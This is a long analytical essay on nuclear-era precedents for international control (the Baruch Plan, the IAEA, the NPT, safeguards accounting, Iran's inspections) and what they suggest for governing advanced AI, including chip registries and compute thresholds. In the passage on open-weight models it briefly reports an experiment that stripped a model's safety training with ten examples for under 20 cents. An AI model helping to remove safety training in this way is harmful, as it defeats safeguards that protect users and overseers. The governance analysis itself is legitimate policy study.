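The United States still had no detailed plan. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three business executives. They visited the bomb plants, worked almost full time for seven weeks, and finished on 16 March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

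The consultants first tried to design a treaty that would ban bombs, leave atomic plants under national control and have inspectors check them. They decided unanimously that this could not work. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors would struggle to find a factory that used a process they had never heard of, and a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

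The consultants' alternative was based on control of uranium, because nobody could make a bomb without it and rich deposits occurred only in certain geological conditions. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the mines and enrichment plants, and operate the reactors that made plutonium. It would also be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do less dangerous work under licence, such as running small research reactors or using radioactive materials in medicine.

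International ownership would make verification much easier. Under a treaty that banned only bombs, inspectors who found a government running a uranium mine would have to follow the ore and work out what the government meant to do with it. If only the Authority could mine uranium, the mine itself would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". An unauthorized reactor or enrichment plant would also be a violation, and building a bomb would require so many of these steps that the consultants thought a country could not hide them all.

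A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend them. They proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that a seizure would warn everyone and other governments would have similar plants within reach. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country might need twelve months to make a bomb after a seizure, or less if it had prepared secretly. The system would therefore have given other countries perhaps a year's warning, during which they could make their own bombs.

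Some of the technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants expected the Authority to supply power stations with fuel that had been treated, or "denatured," to make it useless for weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no such treatment exists. The consultants also hoped that the peaceful uses of atomic energy would attract talented staff and give governments a reason to cooperate. According to Zaidi, Lilienthal later acknowledged that atomic energy had not turned out as the experts expected and that their approach had been misguided.

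### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with many friends in Congress, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), focused on punishing violations.

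The consultants had said little about what would happen to a country that broke the rules. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their scheme relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate penalties. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Under the UN Charter, the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment if it seized one of the Authority's plants.

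The United States had insisted on this veto in San Francisco a year earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto over atomic matters probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which the United States could make without the Council's permission. Baruch was therefore fighting to remove a veto that mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union, even though removing it would have added little to American security.

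The consultants had already proposed most of the sequence for which Baruch gets much of the blame, in which the United States disarmed last. They wanted the Authority to begin by surveying and controlling raw materials, and saw no need for it to learn how to build a bomb until it was ready to do weapons research. They left the date on which the United States would stop making bombs to negotiation, and Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that production need not end when the Authority opened. Baruch replaced the open date with a condition that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after governments had put an adequate system of control into operation and set up the punishments for violations.

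### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order. It banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required governments to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of scientific information, and the veto would remain. The draft did not require any country to give up its plants. On 1 July, with both proposals before the Commission, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test its effect on warships.

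The Soviet position shifted that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes cables from Stalin's files. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Moscow that the delegation was on the defensive because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then denounced Baruch's plan at the General Assembly as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But in November he asked Stalin's permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days.

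This was not enough for the two sides to agree. At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted it.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular inspections of plants that would remain under national control. The American consultants had considered this approach hopeless, but the nuclear agreements of later decades rely on much the same arrangement. In a directive of November 1948, the Soviet Union rejected production quotas unless governments also banned nuclear weapons (Digital Archive, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*). According to OSTI, the information office of the US Department of Energy, the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, and the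 later debate was a token one. The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the monopoly that the United States had offered to give up under the plan. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952.

### Who goes first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. Each proposed an order in which the other would take the larger risk first.

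| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The Soviet Union | The United States |
| What it gives up | The secrecy of its uranium supplies and plants, and later its own bomb programme | Its stock of bombs, within three months |
| What it gets later | The end of the American arsenal | Confidence that nobody else is building bombs |
| What happens if the other side cheats | The United States keeps its bombs and knows where the Soviet plants are | The Soviet Union builds bombs in secret while the United States has none ready |

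Suppose a country is deciding whether to go first. Let *G* be how much better a working agreement would be for it than an arms race, and let *L* be how much worse it would be to go first and then be cheated. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps its word, going first is worthwhile only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). A government that thinks being cheated would be four times as bad as the agreement would be good therefore needs to be more than 80 per cent confident that the other side will keep its word. If the loss and the gain are equal, it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident.

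By the summer of 1946 neither government was close to 80 per cent. Soviet and American leaders had fallen out over Iran and Eastern Europe, and Canada had exposed a Soviet spy ring. *L* was also large for both. The United States had demobilized much of its army and, as OSTI notes, saw the bomb as its counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. For the Soviet Union, a survey of its uranium and plants would have identified targets for American bombers.

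Spreading the Authority's plants around the world would have reduced *L* once the system was working, because nobody would have gained much by seizing them. But the Soviet Union would first have had to get through a transition in which most of the plants were still in the United States. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan broke down in those years, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department sold the report to the public, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

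Governments can make the first move less risky by dividing it into small steps, so that nobody loses much at each one. Vannevar Bush had suggested something like this in November 1945. Countries would begin by sharing basic science, then introduce inspections gradually as they exchanged more practical knowledge, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use at the end. A State Department version a month later let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. Small steps might have helped at the start, but some steps are hard to divide. A country cannot take back the location of a plant once foreign inspectors know it, and giving up its last few bombs is far riskier than going from a hundred to ninety.

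The Soviet plan was less dangerous to the United States than Baruch suggested. The Americans would have kept their plants, uranium and experienced staff, so they could have started making bombs again if the Soviets cheated. But they would have had to discover the cheating in time, and Gromyko's draft contained little that would have helped them do so.

### Why the talks failed

The most common explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the United States offered. This rests partly on Soviet archives, which show that he launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway reads the 1946 cables as evidence that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but not that they thought an agreement was possible or even wanted one. They had good reason to look constructive in public while their scientists caught up.

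Gromyko stated this view most bluntly, saying some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. His recollection is weaker evidence than a document from the time. The reason he gave was that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If that is right, Soviet determination and American intentions were not separate causes. The published cables do not show what Stalin would have done if the United States had offered at the start to stop making bombs.

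Those who blame the American terms for the plan's failure rely mainly on American records, which are quite damaging. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. It is harder to establish what Soviet leaders privately thought of his terms. Molotov's public complaint about the American monopoly fits the text of the plan, but he would have had reason to make it even if he considered the plan fair.

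Secrecy probably did some harm. The United States and Britain had kept the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, their ally during the war, and in August 1946 Congress prohibited sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. An early, open approach to Stalin might have reduced his suspicion, but it probably would not have changed as much as Bohr's supporters sometimes suggest. Soviet spies had already told him about the project, and he had approved a small one of his own in 1942.

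American politics narrowed the choices further. In December 1945, senators had objected to disclosing any information before safeguards were in place, and Baruch was appointed partly because of his standing with Congress. Any treaty would also have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. We do not know whether senators who had welcomed the veto in 1945 would have accepted a treaty that let other countries vote to punish the United States.

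Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. I think the most important was the combination of Stalin's bomb programme and a sequence that required him to stop it before the United States gave up its bombs, since a milder position on punishment would have changed neither. The case also suggests that a dominant power is not enough to create an international institution. The United States had the only atomic bombs and by far the largest economy, yet could not get its plan accepted. It had opened the International Monetary Fund without the Soviet Union, but an atomic authority that left out the country most likely to build the next bomb would have had little purpose.

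### What Zaidi and Dafoe take from it

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind. Their most hopeful lesson is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy. It helps if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that international politics has reached a crisis. Both conditions held in early 1946, when a government with a monopoly on the technology formally considered handing it over. This supports the modest claim that a government can make such an offer, though this one seems to have lost faith in the offer at about the time it announced it.

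They also warn that people support international control for different reasons, and that "realists", who think in terms of national power, may be essential supporters. Byrnes, for example, had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union but came to support cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. Such support can disappear quickly if the realists' calculations change.

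Zaidi and Dafoe find that scientists and engineers had great influence over the proposals but also needed political skill. The consultants' treatment of the transition to international control shows why. They wrote that the order of steps might be "decisive for the acceptability" of control but would not affect whether it worked, so they left the order to diplomats, who then failed to agree on it. A plan for AI would have the same gap if it specified the finished institution in detail but not who stops development or opens up to inspection first.

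The remaining lessons are mostly warnings. Secrecy will shape the debate, public opinion can push governments towards cooperation but is easy to manipulate, and policy comes more from muddle and domestic politics than from grand strategy. A country that tries to cooperate can also lose technology or diplomatic position if the effort fails. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the case as only one observation, whose outcome a large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how the participants reasoned at each point instead of just noting that the plan failed.

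### Freezing a lead

A RAND report, *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (Boudreaux and co-authors, 2025), draws the narrower lesson that rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. It argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance (as reported in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Boudreaux and co-authors contrast the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which in their view became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see some benefit in restraint.

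This is a serious objection to any AI limit that stops everyone where they are. If the United States and China froze the size of their models today, the country with the better models would stay ahead, and the other would have to trust it not to use the pause to extend its lead. But fairness alone may not be enough. If Stalin would have built a bomb under any terms, a more equal plan would also have failed.

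American critics of AI agreements have the opposite worry. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind in several critical areas and intends to cheat. In its view, courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese government would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The institute cites German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control as precedents.

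The two complaints can both be right, because a freeze favours the leader if everyone obeys it and the follower if only the leader does. If the institute is right about China's intentions, that is a strong reason to reject an agreement based on promises, but a weaker reason to reject one that lets each side check the other's compliance. The hard question is then whether such checks exist.

The order of steps may be somewhat easier to settle for AI. A company that pauses a training run keeps its chips and can start again within days, so a government that paused first and then found its rival cheating would lose less than the United States would have lost by destroying its bombs. In the earlier formula, *L* is smaller if the cheating is discovered quickly. But being able to restart so easily also makes an agreement easier to abandon. If a rival could train in secret for several months, the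 loss might be very large, because models improve so fast. Opening data centres to inspectors would also raise a problem like the one the Soviets had with the uranium survey, since a government that learned where its rival's chips were would know what to attack.

### The campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI (2026) wants a global federal organization strong enough to manage AI's greatest risks and share its benefits. The coalition says it launched in July 2024, and its first funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn backs. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, says it includes ten non-governmental organizations and more than forty advisers, and is trying to reach about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump to take the lead on a treaty with China.

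The campaign by the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is still small. After a first roundtable in Washington, it turned to private consultations. The coalition reports that it has working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" it has identified.

Supporters of a Baruch Plan for AI know that the original plan failed, and think a better way of making treaties would prevent another failure. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* argues that ordinary treaty-making would be certain to fail, as it says has happened with climate change and nuclear weapons, and calls for a more inclusive process. It is hard to see how this would have helped in 1946. Ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the report, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union, one of the other two, was building a bomb. A different procedure might produce a fairer text, which would meet part of Boudreaux's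 objection, but China and the United States would each still have to decide whether to go first.

Others take the same history as a reason to aim lower. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a post on the blog Signore Galilei, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to governments' reluctance to surrender sovereignty, and favours measures that would make doing so politically easier. Advocates of a strong organization can reply that partial measures after 1949 did not prevent an arms race. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were more than 10,000 atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1959.

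The original plan also depended on uranium, and AI has no exact equivalent. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn object that people can copy and share AI models and methods indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology needs scarce materials found in particular places. They also doubt that advanced chips will remain a bottleneck. For now, large clusters of chips are probably the best place to apply the consultants' "red light". If only licensed operators could run a data centre above a certain size, inspectors who found an unlicensed one would not have to prove what its owner was training. The rule would do nothing about a finished model that somebody had already copied.

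Transferring ownership of AI to an international authority would be much harder than transferring ownership of nuclear technology would have been in 1946. Uranium then had only limited commercial uses, and the American government controlled the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made material for its bombs. States controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI. Truman could have given Oak Ridge to an international authority with the Senate's consent, but an American president today would first have to buy the largest AI data centres or take them from their owners.

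## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly when it next proposed an international agency for atomic energy, in December 1953. The Soviet Union had tested a partly thermonuclear bomb that August. The postwar opportunity to build institutions had passed, and neither superpower could impose terms on the other. Even so, they helped to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors now check nuclear material in more than 180 countries.

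### Atoms for peace

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953). According to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), the nuclear powers would give the agency weapons-grade uranium and other materials, which it would share with other countries for uses such as farming and medicine. Unlike the 1946 plan, his proposal did not require any country to give up a plant or stop making bombs. Each side would risk only the material it contributed, so the question of who should go first hardly arose.

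Eisenhower had no draft treaty when he gave the speech, so most of the planning came afterward. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* describes talks first with the Soviet Union alone and then among a larger group. Molotov, again the Soviet foreign minister, at first wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons. He also objected that power reactors produce plutonium, so spreading them would help more countries make bombs. He was right about the physics, and in 1974 India tested a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

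The United States went ahead with its allies, and the Soviet Union then joined the talks. Twelve governments agreed on a draft in Washington in the spring of 1956. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) reports that 81 states adopted the Agency's Statute in New York on 23 October, the day the Hungarian uprising against Soviet control began. The Statute entered into force in July 1957, three years and seven months after the speech. *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Bechhoefer, 1959) says the most significant feature of the negotiations "was that they succeeded".

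The Statute gave no state a veto on the Agency's Board of Governors, which takes most decisions by a simple majority. If a state breaks its commitments, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members do have vetoes.

Eisenhower's uranium bank was little used, because supplier countries preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly, which brought them money and influence. The Agency gradually took on another role, checking that buyers kept their promises of peaceful use. Its early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

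### A shared interest in fewer nuclear states

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, and in October 1962 they came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Neither expected to disarm the other by treaty, but both would be worse off if many more countries had nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed ally might drag them into a nuclear war, and a smaller enemy with nuclear weapons might deter them. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers.

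Ireland began pressing the UN for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany some control over the weapons. After the United States dropped the plan, the two superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, leaving the article on inspection blank. They added its text in January 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature that July and entered into force in March 1970.

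The treaty let the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. Every other party promised not to acquire any and to accept inspection. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. A party could leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

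The bargain was unequal, but non-nuclear states had reasons to accept it. A country that gave up the bomb gained some assurance that its neighbours would too, and many non-nuclear states already had a superpower's protection. The outcome counts against the strictest reading of Gilpin, since two rivals made rules without first fighting a war to settle who was stronger. But power still mattered a great deal, because together the rivals dominated everyone else.

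Mutual vulnerability only partly explains the treaty. It helps explain why the superpowers stopped demanding each other's disarmament, but they agreed on non-proliferation because the restrictions fell mainly on other countries. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and alliances, cost and domestic politics must be part of the reason.

Negotiators did not settle the details of inspection until 1971, more than seventeen years after Eisenhower's speech. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn industrial secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. The United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants as well, and the negotiators limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points". Under the resulting model agreement, a non-nuclear state declares all its nuclear material, including what it produces itself.

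### Counting a stock of uranium

Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the Agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power stations use uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while a typical bomb uses around 90 per cent.

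Suppose a country declares a store of highly enriched uranium in 40 canisters, each holding 5 kilograms of uranium-235. During the year it receives four more canisters and ships out six. Inspectors compare the books with what they find:

*expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments = 200 + 20 − 30 = 190 kg*

If the records show 190 kilograms and the measured total is 189.7, the missing 0.3 kilograms is "material unaccounted for". A small difference is normal because no measurement is exact. The inspectors check whether measurement error could explain the difference and whether it keeps growing in the same direction.

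Inspectors also check that the contents of the canisters match the labels. An inspector weighs a canister, measures its radiation to estimate the enrichment, and may send a sample to the Agency's laboratory. A seal shows whether anyone has opened the canister since. One common type is a metal cap with a unique pattern of scratches inside. Inspectors photograph the scratches before they attach the seal and check them against the photograph when they remove it. Cameras record the store between visits.

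The Agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. In the example, a thief would have to empty five canisters. If inspectors choose 15 of the 38 at random, the chance that they miss all five is

*(23 × 22 × 21 × 20 × 19) / (38 × 37 × 36 × 35 × 34) ≈ 0.07*

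so they have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. A thief who took a little from every canister would force them to rely on more precise measurements.

The method is weaker at large plants that process material in bulk. A plant separating 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there need cameras, sensors and frequent checks because they cannot tell from the books alone whether that much plutonium is missing.

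### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings near those the inspectors had been visiting. Iraq had even used a bulky enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. The inspectors had counted the declared material correctly, but their routine work gave them little chance of finding anything else.

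The Agency began asking for plans of new plants much earlier. It also started taking swipe samples, which can reveal tiny particles of uranium long after someone has cleaned a room. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The protocol applies only to states that accept it, and more than 140 have.

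The stronger methods had an early success in North Korea, but the Agency could not act on the findings. Inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. It left the Agency in 1994, which Quartz notes in discussing the model's weaknesses. It also froze its plutonium plants that year under a deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

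### Iran since the strikes

In Iran the Agency has lost track of material that it had already counted. The Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the Agency's last figure as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that is about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, which fits the Agency's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The Agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but inspectors have not verified it since June 2025.

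That month the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, partly because of uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel then began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. The Agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

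Iran suspended cooperation that July, but the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, hitting nuclear facilities among other sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

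On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against. The Arms Control Association notes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that after a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. A referral can therefore lead to penalties when the permanent members agree.

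Iran's government argues that monitoring cannot resume under the threat of further attacks. According to the Associated Press, it also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the Agency to protect confidential information. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran would meet its treaty obligations as long as it remained a party (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments behind the September resolution reply that no technical or safety reason prevents access and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations.

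Iran had obstructed the investigation into the uranium traces well before the bombing, so the attacks do not fully explain its conduct. But they gave Iran a stronger reason to keep inspectors away, since knowing where the uranium is would help anyone planning another strike. The Soviet Union had the same worry about Baruch's survey of its uranium. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and ended the monitoring through which other governments had known how much uranium Iran had.

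### OpenAI's proposals

The comparison with AI became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would have to accept an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test safety and restrict deployment. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make those parts law. The scheme would not cover less capable models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

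Altman returned to the comparison in New Delhi in February 2026. He said such a body would especially need "the ability to rapidly respond", and that early versions of true superintelligence could be a couple of years away (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The IAEA is a discouraging precedent for speed, because its Board did not approve the Additional Protocol until six years after inspectors learned what they had missed in Iraq, and each state then had to decide whether to accept it.

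OpenAI went further in June 2026, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that an international organization should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". It also lists building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. The two positions are consistent if competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But OpenAI's support for a slowdown will mean little until a government proposes one that binds the company.

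In a July article in the Financial Times, after talks between AI executives and G7 leaders, Altman proposed a looser arrangement, a US-led forum that would set standards and assess risks impartially. According to SiliconANGLE, the forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This offer resembles Eisenhower's original one, and the forum would have the same problem as the uranium bank if OpenAI and its competitors sold their best models directly to countries outside it.

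### The case for an AI agency, and its critics

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the proposal in detail. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself, whereas the aviation-style body that Trager and colleagues proposed would certify countries. A separate agreement, the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

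Critics argue that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. O'Shaughnessy (2023), for example, writes in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that AI's risks are often more evolutionary than revolutionary. Belfield replies that government testing of new models can supply the missing evidence. The Agency's history also weakens the objection, because many countries joined to get nuclear technology, and strict inspections came later. An AI agency could start the same way, though it might take just as long to become useful for safety.

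International safeguards can work even when private companies own the technology. Many private companies run nuclear plants, and safeguards work because each government answers for what happens on its territory. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers tracked in 2022. Governments can exercise similar authority over AI companies. In June 2026, a US order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to withdraw two models briefly, according to SiliconANGLE. The difficulty is getting governments to use this authority on behalf of an international body when they see the companies as a national advantage.

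Copying is a much harder problem. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run a small one on ordinary hardware. No inspector could find every copy. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes still wants a body that has some of the IAEA's functions and uses checks built into chips, because restricting models without offering a supervised alternative may push users towards unmonitored places.

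### Can inspectors count chips instead?

Belfield accepts that a finished model can be copied, but argues that training one at the frontier needs equipment that is hard to hide. If 2024 trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use about five gigawatts of power and 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The supply chain is also narrower than for nuclear technology. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

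Under Belfield's plan, each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would trace its owners and make random checks. They could also send a chip a cryptographic puzzle. A late answer would suggest the chip was doing unreported work, without revealing what the work was.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to count it | Weight and enrichment | Serial numbers | No reliable way to count copies |
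| What a thief needs | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | Thousands of chips to train a frontier model | One copy, and chips to run it |
| Does finding it reveal its purpose? | Often, because it has few civilian uses | No, because the same chips do ordinary work | Only partly, because users can adapt it |
| How long it stays useful | Indefinitely | A few years | Until better models are freely available |

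A significant quantity of chips might be roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. That many could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and several governments had considered 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for extra scrutiny by 2024. The estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, which gives about 3 × 10²¹ operations per chip over 90 days.

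Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, about a sixth of the significant quantity. That many chips could still complete the same run in about eighteen months, so a limit on chips would also have to account for time.

This number of chips would fall as training methods improved, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in costs every two years. If that came entirely from better methods, 32,000 chips would become 3,200 after two years and 320 after four. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites or accept that they could control only the newest capabilities. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to train across scattered data centres, would weaken the plan. The plan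 would be most useful for delaying the spread of frontier training, which could give governments time to prepare for each new capability.

Chip counting also leaves open which countries would accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited newcomers much more than the superpowers, whose combined arsenals grew from just under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to figures Gomes cites. A similar agreement between them might keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to other countries while they continued to race each other. To slow frontier development, as OpenAI proposed in June 2026, an agency would have to inspect the leading powers' most advanced projects. The IAEA has never had that authority over the nuclear powers' weapons.

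## Coal, steel and physics: former enemies share control in Europe

The Non-Proliferation Treaty put its strictest rules on the weaker states. In 1950 France proposed a common authority that would apply the same rules to France as to Germany, which had invaded France ten years earlier. By August 1952 the authority was in charge of regulating the coal and steel industries of six countries, without owning them. Five of the six then helped to found CERN, a shared physics laboratory. People who want countries to pool their AI resources usually cite CERN, but the coal and steel authority is the better precedent for governing private companies.

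### Why France offered to share

Steel went into tanks, guns and warships, and steelmakers needed coal. The Ruhr, in western Germany, had the largest concentration of both industries in Western Europe. On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a single High Authority, within an organisation that other countries could join. According to the European Union's text of the *Schuman Declaration May 1950* (1950), this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

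The French government was also worried about competition. The plan came from Jean Monnet, who ran France's modernization programme, and the cabinet discussed it using a memorandum of 3 May. According to Acheson's summary for Washington, *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (1950), the memorandum predicted that Germany would ask to raise its steel capacity to 14 million tons. France would resist until the United States' insistence forced it to yield. German firms would then undercut French ones, France would protect its industry again, and the prewar cartels would return.

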